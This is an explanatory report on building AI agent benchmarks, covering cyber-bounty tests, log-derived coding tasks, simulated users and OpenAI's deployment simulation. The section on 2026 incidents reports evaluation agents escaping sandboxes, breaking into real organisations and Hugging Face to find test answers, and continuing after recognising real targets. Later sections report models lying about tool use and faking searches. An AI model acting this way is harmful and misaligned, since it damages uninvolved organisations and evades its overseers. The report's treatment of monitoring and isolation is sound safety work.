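The first edition, from May 2025, tested eight agents with up to three attempts per task. A later edition of *BountyBench* tested ten. The first edition's results were:

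| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90.0% ($14,152) |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90.0% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
| Custom harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60.0% ($11,285) |
| Custom harness with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% ($0) | 55.0% | 50.0% ($4,420) |
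| Custom harness with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% ($125) | 37.5% | 50.0% ($4,318) |
| Custom harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% ($1,080) | 40.0% | 45.0% ($3,832) |
| Custom harness with o3 | 0.0% ($0) | 37.5% | 35.0% ($3,216) |

Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents sold by OpenAI and Anthropic, did much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. This doesn't show that the models themselves were better at defence than attack, because the harness also affected the scores. o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when run in Codex and 35% when run in the custom harness, which had no special tools for editing files and allowed only 50 model calls. Refusals could also make a model look less able than it is. Codex with o3 refused 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for o3 in the custom harness.

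The invariants lowered the Patch scores considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the custom harness stopped the exploit in 34 of the 40 tasks, but only 24 of those repairs left the system working properly, so the invariants reduced its score from 85% to 60%.

Adding up the agents' dollar totals counts an award again for every agent that earned it. The eight agents together earned $69,508 on Patch, but the total is $14,794 if each award is paid only once. On Detect, the totals are $9,700 and $5,825.

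### What the 2026 tests show

Agents now pass almost every task in some older repair tests. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a budget of $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, which come from publicly recorded flaws in C and C++ programs. It also warns that agents may have memorised the developers' fixes. The grader also tries only one input that used to crash the program, so a patch could pass by suppressing that crash without removing the flaw, or pass despite breaking something else.

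Hints make a large difference when the agent has to find the flaw itself. ZeroDayBench, published in March, takes 22 known flaws and puts them into different open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time without hints and 95.7% with full information, according to the directory Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, so its score without hints is a poor guide to what the best agents can find.

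The order of difficulty also varies between tests. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which covers smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cantina's *evmbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that the best scores in February were 72.2% for exploiting flaws, 45.6% for detecting them and 41.5% for repairing them. In BountyBench, repairs had the highest top score. But the three EVMbench tasks cover different numbers of flaws, so their difficulty may differ for reasons other than the type of task.

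*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 tasks from the Linux kernel and two browser JavaScript engines. During the tests, agents found three vulnerabilities outside the answer key, and the work earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. A bounty for a new flaw is strong evidence of ability because the model can't have memorised the report.

### Why the dollar score is hard to interpret

SEC-bench's *Claude Code (v2.1.81) + Opus 4.6 (high)* lists awards for individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22 of 103 tasks (21%) but earned $197,000 of the $1,540,750 available (13%). Half of the tasks it solved have no listed award, so they add nothing to its total. A few tasks with large awards can also dominate the total, as with freelance payouts. GPT-5.4 earned $486,000 on the same tasks, according to SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, and 68% of that came from six awards of $55,000 each.

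Award sizes reflect each programme's rules and budget as well as the danger of the flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty programme, for example, gives 80% of the money to the person who reports the flaw and 20% to the project that repairs it. The award for a repair is therefore a poor measure of how hard the repair was. A builder who combines programmes should also report each one separately.

SCONE-bench, from Anthropic, adds up the simulated money that agents steal from copies of smart contracts instead of using awards. This is closer to the possible damage, but it works only where a flaw gives direct access to money. It would assign no value to deleting a Lunary customer's project.

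### Public answers and secret flaws

A bounty report often explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. In one BountyBench run, Claude Code received the report's title, which contained the flaw's public catalogue number. It looked up the official description on the web and then passed the task.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit memorisation by choosing recent reports, 85% of them from 2024 or 2025. Of the $9,700 that agents earned on Detect, $7,920 came from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so memorised reports probably don't explain most of the total. However, programmes usually publish a report only after the repair, so the model may still have trained on the corrected code. Builders should therefore check the repair date as well as the report date. Moving a flaw into another project, as ZeroDayBench does, makes a memorised fix less useful.

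Using an undisclosed flaw would avoid contamination, but publishing the task could help criminals attack systems that still have the flaw. The builder has to keep the task private until the software's owner has fixed the flaw and users have had time to update. By then the fix may be public and the task contaminated. If an agent finds a new flaw during a test, the builder should also report it to the owner before releasing the logs.

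### When test agents reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that agents in security evaluations had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag puzzles with invented targets. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, meant that the agent had internet access even though the instructions said it did not.

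One invented company also shared its name with a real website. When the agent had trouble reaching the invented company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, an agent uploaded harmful software to a public code registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed the intrusions.

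The three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model had already broken in when it realised its target was real, and it then stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

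OpenAI's agents were in a more restricted environment, with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they escaped through previously unknown flaws in this service. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. A primary motive was to find answers to the test, so this was an extreme case of contamination by lookup.

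The test itself probably contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198. Some of these tasks may have no known solution. A bounty-based test can avoid this problem because the builder has already exploited and repaired the bug, which proves that the task is possible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several warning signs. One team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

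| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What left the test open | Internet access that nobody had checked | A shared software service with internet access and unknown flaws |
| What else failed | No real-time monitoring; no stated limits on where to look for the flag | No monitoring of the models' reasoning; slow response to warnings |
| Immediate response | Stopped all its cyber evaluations | Stopped active runs of the test and locked away the main model involved |
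| Later changes | More monitoring of test logs; stricter checks on outside suppliers | Stronger isolation; mandatory monitoring for capable models; clearer rules on who can stop a run |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

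### A convincing test or a sealed one

A realistic target makes a security test more informative, but it also makes it harder for an agent to tell a simulated company from a real one. Telling the agent that everything is simulated doesn't solve this, because if the test's isolation fails, the agent may treat real systems as part of the exercise. Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better, but in Anthropic's incidents, believing the targets were simulated made harmful behaviour more likely.

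Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its agents off the internet. Builders should give such instructions, but they can't rely on them alone. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real system, and some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after reasoning that this was probably unauthorised.

Adding the public product's safeguards has a different drawback. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but evaluators often remove safeguards deliberately to learn what the underlying model can do. They can still learn this if they put the protection outside the model, using network barriers and monitors that can stop a run.

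Tasks built from bounties in open-source software are relatively easy to isolate from the internet, since the builder can run the application, its database and the agent on a closed network. The builder should download the necessary packages in advance and store them on a server with no outside connection. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet from every machine the agent can use. The builder should also check whether any invented company names match real web addresses.

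A sealed agent can't search for documentation or study similar flaws online, as a human researcher would, so its score may be too low. An offline library can make up for some of this, but software that depends on live cloud services needs simulated substitutes, which may not behave like the originals. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of when the realism of internet access justifies the risk. Evaluators can report that a score may be too low, but an agent with internet access might attack organisations that never agreed to take part. The case for sealing the test is much stronger when agents run without their usual safeguards.

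## Turning logged coding-agent sessions into runnable tasks

BountyBench's builders could install the flawed software and confirm that the attack worked. The log of a coding-agent session rarely comes with an installable copy of the software involved. It records what the developer typed, which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. The builder has to work out what the files and software looked like at the start, and how to grade an agent that takes a different approach from the logged one. REAP, the pipeline behind Meta's Harvest benchmark, can draw on the company's own codebase, while Trace2Eval has little more than the transcript to work from.

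### How REAP uses Meta's codebase

Jha and colleagues keep the developer's exact words and use the accepted code change to build the rest of the task:

1. They link each conversation to one change. Meta's assistant logs which of its suggestions the developer accepted and kept in the final version.
2. They filter the requests. Besides messages that name the finished change, they remove automatic ones, such as a standard prompt to resolve conflicting edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads each remaining request, without seeing any code, and assigns it to one of 17 categories. Bug fixes, features and refactoring stay. Explanations, documentation and purely visual changes go, because tests can't check them reliably.
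3. They reverse the change in today's code, or drop the task if later edits make this impossible.
4. They narrow down the existing tests that the change might affect. The same model keeps a test if the change edits it, if it depends on the changed code, or if it sits in the same or a directly related test file. A similar name is not enough.
5. They keep a test if it fails on the third run against the reversed code, unless the log shows a known infrastructure fault.

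These steps reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks.

Step 3 causes three problems. As the codebase changes, more old changes become impossible to reverse, so Jha and colleagues rerun the pipeline regularly instead of freezing the benchmark. Scores from two editions are therefore comparable only on tasks that appear in both. The reversal can also reveal the answer, because an agent with a tool that lists local edits could see exactly which lines had just been removed. Finally, the rebuilt code lacks any edits the developer had made but not yet committed. Jha and colleagues plan to capture these by recording snapshots of the developer's workspace. Any company that controls its own logging could start doing this now, since a snapshot is much easier to save than to reconstruct.

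### Checking the filters

Two of the researchers judged 100 requests and 50 pairs of a change and a test by hand. They agreed with each other on 85% of the requests but only 70% of the pairs, then discussed their differences to reach a joint verdict. The request classifier agreed with that verdict on 87% of the requests, and the test classifier on 86% of the pairs. The models therefore seem about as reliable as another person.

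The 87% comes from a sample split evenly between requests the classifier had kept and requests it had discarded, so it may not reflect the classifier's accuracy in practice. Ten of the 13 errors were among the discarded requests. If the classifier discarded three requests for every one it kept, then out of 400 requests it would keep 100, 94 of them suitable, and discard about 60 other suitable ones. The benchmark would lose almost 40% of the work that tests could have checked.

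The order of the filters also matters. Jha and colleagues originally ran every candidate test once before checking whether it was relevant. In a large shared build system, tests often fail because a machine runs out of memory or time. Such a test looks like a fail-to-pass test, and later it passes even if the agent does nothing, which inflates the score. Running every candidate several times would have taken too many resources, so they checked relevance first and reran only the relevant tests. From the same pool of changes, the new order produced 132 tasks instead of 108 and added tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript. However, it kept only about 60% of the tasks involving the removal of unused code that the old order had found.

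Having more tasks doesn't prove that the additional ones are sound. Only the third run determines whether a task is accepted, so a task with an unreliable test could pass twice, fail once and enter the benchmark. Builders can catch many of these tasks with little effort by submitting an empty answer to every task and removing any task where that answer passes.

Five models, the newest from early 2026, attempted each of the 132 tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 58.2%, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within about one percentage point of it, and Jha and colleagues warn against choosing among the three on this evidence. The benchmark was more useful for testing whether models benefit from Meta's internal notes, in which developers explain the codebase. Meta could not have learned this from a test on public code. The notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in a basic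 harness but gave no benefit in a harness with about three times as many tools.

### How Trace2Eval rebuilds a workspace from the log

Shi and colleagues had no codebase to go back to. They drew 300 candidates from about 20,000 sessions recorded in June and July 2026. To narrow these to the final 129 tasks, they had a language model vote five times on whether to keep each candidate, and people decided the borderline cases. This step removed trivial edits and requests that depended on unrecoverable private files or on services that need a login.

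Where a task needs files or software, AI agents rebuild them in four steps:

1. They copy every file whose contents appear in the log. If the original agent edited a file, they restore the earlier version, and they leave out anything it created.
2. They fill the gaps. One agent writes missing code to fit the parts that are visible, which it must not alter. Another downloads public material such as datasets.
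3. They infer the software. If the original agent used a program before installing anything, the program must have been there from the start. If it installed a package halfway through, the package should be missing until then.
4. They repeat the recorded tool calls in the rebuilt workspace, compare the results with the log, and repair whatever differs. After about three rounds at most, a person checks the result.

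The comparison in the last step gives each workspace a *replay score*, the mean agreement between the recorded and the replayed tool results. If $n$ calls have a rating and $m_t$ is the rating for call $t$, from 0 for a completely different result to 1 for an identical one, then

$$\text{replay score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t$$

A language model assigns the ratings. Here is a made-up session with five calls:

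| Recorded call | Result in the rebuilt workspace | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings file | Identical | 1.0 |
| List the source folder | Identical | 1.0 |
| Run the tests | Same failures, slightly different warnings | 0.9 |
| Show the database version | An older version | 0.6 |
| Start the web server | Crashes because a file is missing | 0.0 |

The ratings add up to 3.5, so the replay score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. But if the task is to change a web page, this workspace may be useless, because the task depends on the server call, the only one that failed completely. If that call had no rating, perhaps because it never finished, the score would rise to 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Builders should therefore check the lowest ratings and the number of unrated calls as well as the mean.

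### How good are the rebuilt workspaces?

The published quality figures come from separate trials, not from the 129 tasks. In a trial with 100 sessions, 57 needed files. Human reviewers accepted 38 of the 46 reconstructions they could assess (82.6%). Counting the other 11 as failures would lower the rate to 67%.

In another trial, Shi and colleagues rebuilt and scored 132 of 143 sessions. The mean replay score rose from 0.8192 to 0.9175 after the agents made repairs based on the replay, and 119 of the 132 sessions scored at least 0.8.

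The repairs appeared to help most in the worst cases. In a smaller comparison, the mean rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for the hardest group and fell from 0.99 to 0.93 for the easiest. Part of this pattern may be chance, because Shi and colleagues sorted the sessions by their scores without these repairs, and a group picked for unusually low or high scores tends to score closer to the average when measured again.

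A high replay score also shows only that the old agent's route works. The recovery agents repaired the workspace until the old agent's calls gave the right results, but a new agent may open files that the old one never touched, and some of these may be guesses or empty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tasks sometimes lack essential files even after a person has checked them. Before trusting a task, a builder could ask a developer to solve it in the rebuilt workspace by a different route.

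### Trace2Eval's rubric and judge

The log contains no tests, so Shi and colleagues grade the finished work with a rubric. They drew its 11 criteria from the common reasons people gave for preferring one piece of code to another. Experts weighted accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%. AI agents inspect the code, run the program and take screenshots, and a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. The whole process runs three times, and the final score is a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100.

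To calibrate the judge, two people independently graded 56 pieces of work. A third person read their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set a reference grade for each piece. Shi and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its grades closer to the reference grades.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the criteria, the judge reached 0.173 against the reference, compared with 0.542 for the two human graders. That comparison favours the humans, because the third person had read their grades. In a fairer comparison that leaves out the reference, the two humans reached 0.341 with each other and the judge reached 0.144 with them. The researchers also seem to have measured the judge's agreement on the same material they used to tune it, which would give it an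 advantage it would lack on new work.

Shi and colleagues emphasise a more favourable figure, the rate of agreement on whether the work deserved any points. The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time and the humans 92.9%. But high agreement is easy to reach if most of the work deserves some points. On readability, the judge's agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa just below zero), though the two humans also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The judge can probably tell working software from a failure, but the evidence doesn't support using it to decide which of two good programs is better.

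In the detailed results, the score for implementing the requirements is exactly 2.0 points higher than the score for running correctly in all 38 sets of scores, which cover every model and harness before and after revision. This raises another doubt, because separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time. Until Shi and colleagues explain the constant gap, readers should not treat the scores for individual criteria as independent evidence.

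On the first attempt, overall scores in the Claude Code harness ranged from 76.6 for MiniMax-M3 to 92.4 for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 76.9 in Claude Code and 85.7 in another harness, OpenHands. In a second experiment, models received feedback based on the rubric and revised their work, which raised scores by 10 points on average. A second attempt without feedback also raised scores, but by less. In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 19.3 points with feedback and 5.8 without. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the rubric, but the judge used the same rubric to grade the revisions, so some of the gain may come from telling the models the grading criteria. Individual cases are more convincing, such as a login service that did not compile at first but answered requests correctly after the revision.

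### RealClawBench uses scripts to grade the work

A builder can avoid an unreliable judge by accepting only tasks that a script can grade. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with sessions from OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an agent work with a user's files and tools. The sessions came from employees of an organisation that runs OpenClaw internally and had authorised the sessions' use for research.

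Like Trace2Eval, the pipeline rebuilds the files and software from the log. If a task needs a private service, the builders either supply a stand-in that behaves similarly or reject the task. They rewrite the user's message so that it makes sense without the rest of the conversation. For each task, they also write a Python program that checks the final state. The program may check that a file exists, has the right format or contains certain text, and it should return the same result every time. The builders drop anything that has to be judged by taste.

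| | Harvest | Trace2Eval | RealClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's exact words | Distilled from the session | Rewritten to stand alone |
| Starting state | Today's code with one change reversed | Rebuilt from the log, partly by inference | Rebuilt from the log, with stand-ins for some services |
| Grader | Tests the company already had | A model with an 11-part rubric | A script written for each task |
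| Tasks | 132 | 129 | 281 |
| Best first-attempt score | 58.2% solved | 92.4 out of 100 for quality | 65.8% solved |

The best scores are not comparable, because a Trace2Eval score measures quality and not the share of tasks solved.

Of the 14 models tested on RealClawBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. GPT-OSS 120B scored lowest at 42.7%. One task asked the agent to stop a program from including secret access tokens in an error message. Some agents fixed the problem but failed the task because they didn't print a confirmation that the grading script checked for. A script applies the same rule every time, but that rule may not match what the user cared about.

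Lv and colleagues don't report how often their scripts disagree with people. They do compare human verdicts with those of an AI auditor, but the auditor plays no part in the scores, so the comparison doesn't measure the scripts' reliability. The auditor agreed with people 81.5% of the time when given tool results and other evidence from the run, but only 31.7% when given just the task, the rubric and the agent's final output. This is a good reason to give a model judge evidence of the agent's actions as well as its own account of them.

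The rewriting also makes it hard to judge how realistic the requests are. Lv and colleagues count it as a sign of realism that 91.8% of their instructions state a constraint, such as a file path, a format or a quantity, compared with 42.3% in SWE-bench. But a script can check the output only if its location and format are specified, so a rewriter is likely to add such details. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, most real opening requests named the bug or feature and added very little. Counting constraints the same way in the raw OpenClaw messages would show how much of the 91.8% came from users.

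### The recorded user was answering a different agent

About half of the JetBrains sessions had more than one user message, and later messages are hard to reuse. For example, a developer's complaint that the agent committed its work too early would make no sense if a new agent hadn't committed anything. The new agent may also do something the recorded one never did, and the log can't show how the developer would have reacted.

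Jha and colleagues avoid the problem by using only conversations with a single developer message. Every agent then gets exactly what a real person typed, and nobody has to guess how the developer would have replied. But this leaves out sessions in which the developer had to correct the agent or changed their mind. Trace2Eval, RealClawBench, and Lu and colleagues instead condense a session into one request. This lets them use longer sessions, but the agent may learn at the start what the user worked out only after seeing a first attempt.

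According to *SWE-WhatIf*, which presents a rival method, SWE-Together keeps the conversation going by turning the user's recorded messages into a script with a condition for sending each one. A language model decides when each condition is met, but it must keep to the recorded content and order.

*SWE-WhatIf* simulates the user based on their goals in the logged session. A language model reads the session and lists each goal, what would satisfy it, and what led the user to raise or drop it. For example, a user might want a bug fixed without the agent skipping the failing test, or might ask for a new test only once a feature exists. After each step by the new agent, the simulator checks which goals the agent has met and which have become relevant. It then writes a reply in the user's style, matching features such as message length and punctuation. If the agent stops making progress on a goal,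 the simulated user drops that goal.

### How faithful are the simulated users?

*SWE-WhatIf* tested several user simulators on 89 recorded sessions. In one test, each simulator wrote the user's next reply at every point in a session, and a language model rated how closely that reply matched the real one in content and style. The researchers then reworded the sessions and repeated the test.

A third test checked how the simulators respond to unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers told one agent to repeat actions that the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. With a faithful simulated user, the agent that avoids them should usually finish more of the work with less correction. If a simulator responds to both agents the same way, each should do better about half the time.

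| | *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulator | SWE-Together's simulator | A model given only the user's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real replies (0–100) | 49.1 | 45.9 | 25.6 |
| The same after rewording | 45.1 | 44.7 | 25.2 |
| Win rate of the agent that avoids the actions | 66.3% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| Replays in which the user passively went along at least once | 5.6% | 96.1% | 1.7% |
| Replays with at least one request the real user never made | 52.2% | 44.9% | 64.0% |

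Only *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulator distinguished the two agents more often than chance would explain. SWE-Together's simulator often had no scripted line that fit the new situation, so it accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

Neither simulator comes close to reproducing the person. A similarity of 49 is about the middle of the judge's five-point scale. Both simulators were also given information from the replies they were trying to reproduce, so the test measures how well they use a recording, not how well they predict an unseen reply. The makers of the winning simulator ran the comparison themselves. For 24 of the 89 sessions, they had a language model write the SWE-Together scripts, which may be worse than the ones SWE-Together's own builders would have written.

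Unnecessary requests can also distort an agent's score. To account for the user's effort, *SWE-WhatIf* multiplies the share of goals met, $s$, by a factor that compares how often the real and the simulated user had to write:

$$\text{adjusted success} = s \times \frac{n_\text{real}+1}{n_\text{sim}+1}$$

Here $n_\text{real}$ and $n_\text{sim}$ are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users send after the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals and the real user sent three messages. If the simulated user also sends three, the score is 80%. If it sends five, using the extra two to ask to see changes the real user never asked about, the score falls to 80% × 4/6, or 53%, although the agent did nothing wrong.

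In a small study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions with three agents, and 14 then changed how they ranked the agents. The study doesn't show that the new rankings were more accurate. The researchers could have tested this by having the same people use the agents on similar work and comparing their experience with the replays.

For now, single-message tasks are the safer basis for a headline score. A simulated user is better suited to a separate test of how much correction an agent needs. The builder should run that test with at least two simulators, because a difference between agents that appears with only one simulator may come from that simulator.

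### What the filters do to realism

All three pipelines were built because public benchmarks don't resemble real use closely enough, but the pipelines' filters favour requests that are clear, complete and easy to check. The filters for RealClawBench kept only 12.9% of sessions. Lv and colleagues had 40,713 sessions after removing automatic messages. Of these, 6,995 had a long enough request, a clear purpose and no secrets or duplicates, and 5,260 of those also had a result that a script could verify. Most of the later drop to 281 tasks came from sampling, because the builders needed only a few hundred, so it is weak evidence of how usable the sessions were.

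Lv and colleagues argue that the filters did not distort the mix of tasks. They compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools, by task type and by the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. The distributions were very close, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05 on each measure. But none of these measures captures how vague or difficult a request is, so a benchmark can contain the right share of bug fixes and still include only those that somebody described well. The user-message counts also come from the original sessions, whereas the agent under test gets a single instruction.

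Jha and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias. They say their scores apply to the testable part of Meta's work, not to production traffic as a whole, and that the surviving tasks are probably cleaner and better specified.

Differences between these tests and production bias the scores in both directions. Removing vague requests probably raises the scores. Removing trivial edits, as Trace2Eval does, lowers them, and so do missing files and scripts that reject good work. An agent that can't ask questions is also at a disadvantage compared with one whose user is at the keyboard. We can't tell from the benchmark alone whether 58.2% overestimates or underestimates how often Meta's developers get what they ask for.

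The bias does less harm when a company uses the benchmark to choose between two models or harnesses, provided that the same one would also win on the missing requests. A company with its own product can check this by running A/B tests, in which it gives different versions of the agent to different groups of users and compares the results. Jha and colleagues built Harvest partly because such tests take weeks and can give some users a worse product, but even a few would show whether the version that wins on the benchmark also wins with users, including those whose requests the filters would have discarded.

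## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

A builder who needs only a model's next reply can skip most of this reconstruction, because the conversation so far already contains much of what the model has to respond to. Some early chatbot benchmarks worked this way. OpenAI now does the same with large random samples of its own traffic to predict how a new model will behave once people use it.

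### Chat benchmarks from user logs

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from the WildChat project. Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's public release to exclude these tasks so that models would be less likely to train on them. In one task, the user wants a "beautiful and poetic" essay about the G20 summit, with more than 1,200 words and references to ancient Indian history. To select the tasks, Lin and colleagues kept only the last conversation from each device and dropped anything toxic, very short or not in English. Three language models then rated each task's difficulty, and Lin and colleagues kept those that at least one model rated harder than "easy". People then removed requests that made no sense.

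Chat logs contain no answer key, so language models wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, such as whether an essay has more than 1,200 words. GPT-4 Turbo used the checklist to score each reply from 1 to 10, or to compare it with replies from three other models. Because model judges tend to prefer long answers, Lin and colleagues counted a narrow win as a tie if the winning reply was much longer.

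Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered more heavily. Their benchmark, Arena-Hard, started from 200,000 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the researchers discarded any prompt with fewer than six of them. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, so a popular topic counted no more than a rare one. A model judge compared each of the tested model's replies with a fixed baseline model's reply twice, with the order swapped the second time.

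Li and colleagues built two benchmarks from WildChat prompts, one with 250 filtered prompts and the other with 250 random ones. The filtered set's model ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.46 for the random set. Many ordinary requests are probably so easy that they don't separate good models from mediocre ones.

Many builders who want to measure ability have since moved to agent tasks like those in Harvest and RealClawBench. For chat, OpenAI has built harder tests from its own traffic because models were doing too well on its older ones. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these "Production Benchmarks", which are made from conversations in which existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

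### How deployment simulation works

To estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, OpenAI replays a random sample of conversations instead of a difficult selection. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in June 2026:

1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
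2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the graders.** They add any new kind to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
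5. **Check.** After the release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The audit matters because a new model can misbehave in ways its predecessor never did. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found this behaviour, so the audit would have alerted OpenAI in advance.

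The replay stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Tools are a bigger difficulty because a web search today may return different results from the original, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools.

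### What carries over to capability tests

Deployment simulation mainly measures how a model tends to behave, because its graders check for misbehaviour and not for whether a reply solved the user's problem. But OpenAI suggests that the technique could simulate any property of a model in use, which would include its success rate. Random sampling, fixed graders and a check after release would work the same way in a capability test.

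A logged conversation doesn't usually show what would count as a successful reply, but users sometimes help by reporting a mistake. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. It checks whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. The overall figure is the better guide to accuracy, since a model can avoid its predecessors' mistakes and still make new ones.

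A replay is also a poor test of the most a model can do. People tend to ask for what they expect the current model to manage, so the log will contain few of the requests people would make of a much stronger model. Each request gets one reply, whereas a capability evaluation may allow many attempts. The new model also has to continue from the old model's earlier replies, including any mistakes in them. A builder can avoid this last problem by reporting results for opening messages separately.

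### How good were the forecasts?

The 1.3 million conversations in the June study came from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. With four releases, Williams and colleagues could make three forecasts, each of how a new model would behave in its predecessor's conversations. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others are kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample leaves out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

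For nine of the harmful-content categories, the simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the selected prompts did so in 7 (54%).

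The simulation's lead is less decisive than it looks. Three of the selected prompts' six misses were on extremist content. No model failed any of the selected prompts in that category, so the prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the selected prompts got 9.

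Assuming that nothing will change is a harder forecast to beat. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's real rates. These are some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
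| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have given a much closer estimate.

To compare the two forecasts across all the categories, Williams and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If $p$ is the forecast rate and graders flag $K$ of $N$ real replies, then

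$$\text{NLL} = -\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and a lower value is better. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, because the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools. The p-value was 0.66. If the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two thirds of the time by chance, so the study gives no reason to think that it beats the assumption of no change overall.

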